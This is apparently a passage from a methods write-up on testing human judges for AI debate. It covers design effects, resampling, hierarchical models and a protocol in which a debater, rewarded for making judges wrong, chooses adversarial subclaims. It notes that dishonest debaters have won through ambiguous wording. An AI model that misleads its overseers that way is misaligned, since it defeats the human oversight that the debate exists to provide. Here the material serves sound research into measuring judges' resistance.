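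If 20 judges each assess 30 subclaims and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 3.9, and the 600 judgments carry as much information as about 154 independent ones. In practice, most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, though the range is wide. At 0.20, the 600 judgments would be equivalent to about 88 independent ones.

Collecting more judgments from the same people soon adds little. With 20 judges and a correlation of 0.1 between judgments by the same judge, an unlimited number of judgments would give no more information than 200 independent ones, whereas 60 judges with ten subclaims each would give as much as about 316 (author's own arithmetic). A study that ignores this correlation will report intervals that are too narrow, as *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* warns about medical surveys.

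Judgments of the same subclaim are also dependent, because a misleading subclaim will fool many judges. Suppose judgments of the same subclaim by different judges have a correlation of 0.3. The table shows the number of independent judgments equivalent to 600 judgments by 20 judges, for different numbers of subclaims (author's own arithmetic).

| Different subclaims | Judges per subclaim | Equivalent independent judgments |
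|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 62 |
| 60 | 10 | 91 |
| 150 | 4 | 125 |
| 600 | 1 | 154 |

*The story vs the storyteller* planned for this problem in a study of videos in which patients talked about reducing their opioid use. Each of 48 clips received 24 ratings, and the researchers estimated that the 1,152 ratings were worth only 67 to 92 independent ones.

### Resampling and pooling judges

Resampling gives intervals that allow for both kinds of dependence without a separate formula for each statistic. To resample by judge, a researcher draws 20 judges at random from the 20 in the study, allowing repeats, and keeps all the reports of each judge drawn. They recalculate the statistic, repeat the process a few thousand times, and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval. To resample by claim, the researcher draws subclaims instead, drawing separately from the true and the false ones so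 that the base rate stays the same.

The interval from resampling judges shows how much the result might change if other people judged the same subclaims, while the interval from resampling subclaims keeps the judges fixed and varies the subclaims. A laboratory that plans to use new judges on new subclaims needs to resample both at once.

When comparing two protocols or two sets of subclaims, researchers should use resampling to compute an interval for the difference between them. Merkle and Hartman's separate intervals for the resolution of Systems 2 and 3 overlapped, but their interval for the difference excluded zero because the two estimates tended to rise and fall together across resamples. The same can happen when researchers resample judges or subclaims.

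A hierarchical model estimates the separate effects of judges and subclaims. *How Far Are We?* (2026), a study of mathematical modeling contests, uses a simple version in which a score is the sum of an overall average, an effect for the item, an effect for the rater, and random error. For debate judges, the model also needs a slope for each judge:

report = average + judge's bias + subclaim's effect + judge's slope × (outcome − ½) + error

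The model treats the judges' biases and slopes as draws from a wider population, so it adjusts each judge's estimated bias and slope towards the average. The adjustment is larger for judges whose own data give less precise estimates.

Suppose each judge assesses 15 true and 15 false subclaims, the average slope is 0.36, and true slopes vary between judges with a standard deviation of 0.1. A judge with an observed slope of 0.60 would then have an estimated true slope of about 0.47 (author's own arithmetic). If that judge had the best result among twenty, the result would usually be partly luck, and a laboratory that hired the judge expecting a slope of 0.60 would probably be disappointed.

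Simple models can miss biases that appear only on certain questions. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) estimates how strict each rater is and how well each distinguishes between levels of clinical performance. Two raters were clearly stricter than the others on an item about confirming the necessary information for each disease, and at least one of them didn't show this strictness on the other items. In a debate study, a judge might similarly be too trusting only about technical subclaims, and a debater would look for that weakness.

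Twenty judges is a small sample for estimating how much judges vary. With so few, ordinary fitting methods can estimate that variation as exactly zero, which makes the other results look more certain than they are. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of automated grading, also had few groups and refitted its model with Bayesian methods for that reason. These methods combine the data with prior assumptions about plausible values, so researchers should check whether different assumptions would change the conclusion.

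### Subclaims and questions for the judges

The subclaims need answers that the researchers can establish but the judges can't look up, such as how a piece of unpublished code behaves. If 5% of those answers are wrong, even a perfect judge will have an apparent slope of only 0.90 (author's own arithmetic). The wording also has to be precise, because dishonest debaters in earlier OpenAI experiments could win by using ambiguous language, as AISI notes. Two people should therefore independently check the answer and the meaning of each subclaim.

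Researchers can fix the base rate by writing a true and a false version of every subclaim, such as "the server runs version 3.2" and "the server runs version 3.1". For the random set, they use the true version of half the subclaims, chosen at random, and the false version of the rest. Judges then can't gain resolution just by knowing that claims on one topic are usually true. Researchers should tell judges that about half the subclaims are true, so that a wrong guess about the base rate isn't mistaken for poor judgment. Judge A would be perfectly calibrated in such a study, so researchers should report the slope alongside calibration results.

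The researchers should ask the judges for the probability that the subclaim is true, from 0% to 100%, and tell them that 50% means they have no idea. This avoids the ambiguity of Rahman and colleagues' confidence ratings. The researchers should pay the judges according to a proper scoring rule.

### Random and adversarial subclaims

A random sample shows how judges do on ordinary subclaims, but a debater will look for unusual ones. The study therefore needs a second set, chosen by a person or model with a reward for making judges wrong. One possible procedure starts with 300 subclaims, each with a short exchange of arguments:

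1. The researchers set aside 60 at random.
2. A few pilot judges assess another 100, and the debater sees their reports and the right answers.
3. The debater picks 60 of the remaining 140, using the true version of 30 and the false version of the other 30.
4. Twenty new judges each assess 30 subclaims from each set, in mixed order and without knowing which set a subclaim belongs to.

Fixing the number of true and false versions keeps the base rate equal in both sets. New judges and new subclaims matter because the debater will choose partly based on chance errors in the pilot. If the researchers measured performance on the pilot reports, those errors would make the debater look more effective than it is.

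If judges and subclaims vary as in the earlier examples, the difference in slope between the two sets has a standard error of about 0.07. The study would then usually detect a fall of 0.2, but it could easily miss a smaller one that still matters. In the earlier example where trained debaters persuaded judge B to believe ten more false claims, the slope fell from 0.36 to 0.24. This study would detect a fall of that size a little less than half the time (author's own arithmetic).

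The researchers can also use the two sets to test recalibration directly. They fit the logistic equation to the judges' reports on random subclaims, use it to correct the reports on the ones the debater chose, and check whether the Brier score improves. If it doesn't, a correction learned from random subclaims doesn't protect against this debater. A second round, in which the debater sees the first results and chooses from fresh subclaims, would show whether the judges' performance keeps falling.

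A study of this size can show that judges fall short of the accuracy that the six-level example of prover-estimator debate required, but it can't confirm that they reach it. To show with 95% confidence that a judge who answers only 0 or 1 is right about more than 99.2% of true subclaims, researchers would need at least 373 independent judgments of true subclaims with no mistakes (author's own arithmetic).

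### A reporting template

Before the results, a report on such a study should state:

- the exact event and scale, for example "the probability that the subclaim as worded is true, from 0% to 100%", and how the judges' pay depended on their reports;
- the number of judges, true subclaims and false subclaims, and the number of judgments per judge and per subclaim;
- who established the answers, and how often the checkers disagreed;
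- who chose the adversarial subclaims, what that debater knew about the judges, and what the reward was;
- the main test and the equivalence margin, with the reasons for choosing them and the date of the choice;
- how the analysis treated reports of 0 and 1, and whether the intervals come from resampling judges, subclaims or both.

The researchers should also publish every report with its judge, subclaim and right answer, so that others can calculate whatever the summary leaves out.

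The results fit in one table. The one below shows long-run values for judge B, first on ordinary claims and then against the trained debaters (author's own arithmetic). A real study would add a 95% interval to each estimate and a 90% interval to any value compared with an equivalence margin.

| Statistic | Random subclaims | Chosen subclaims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.22 | +0.06 |
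| UNC | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Slope | 0.36 | 0.24 | −0.12 |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Mean report − base rate | 0 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Logistic intercept | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Logistic slope | 1.00 | 0.65 | −0.35 |
| Typical Z, 60 subclaims | 0 | 1.9 | +1.9 |
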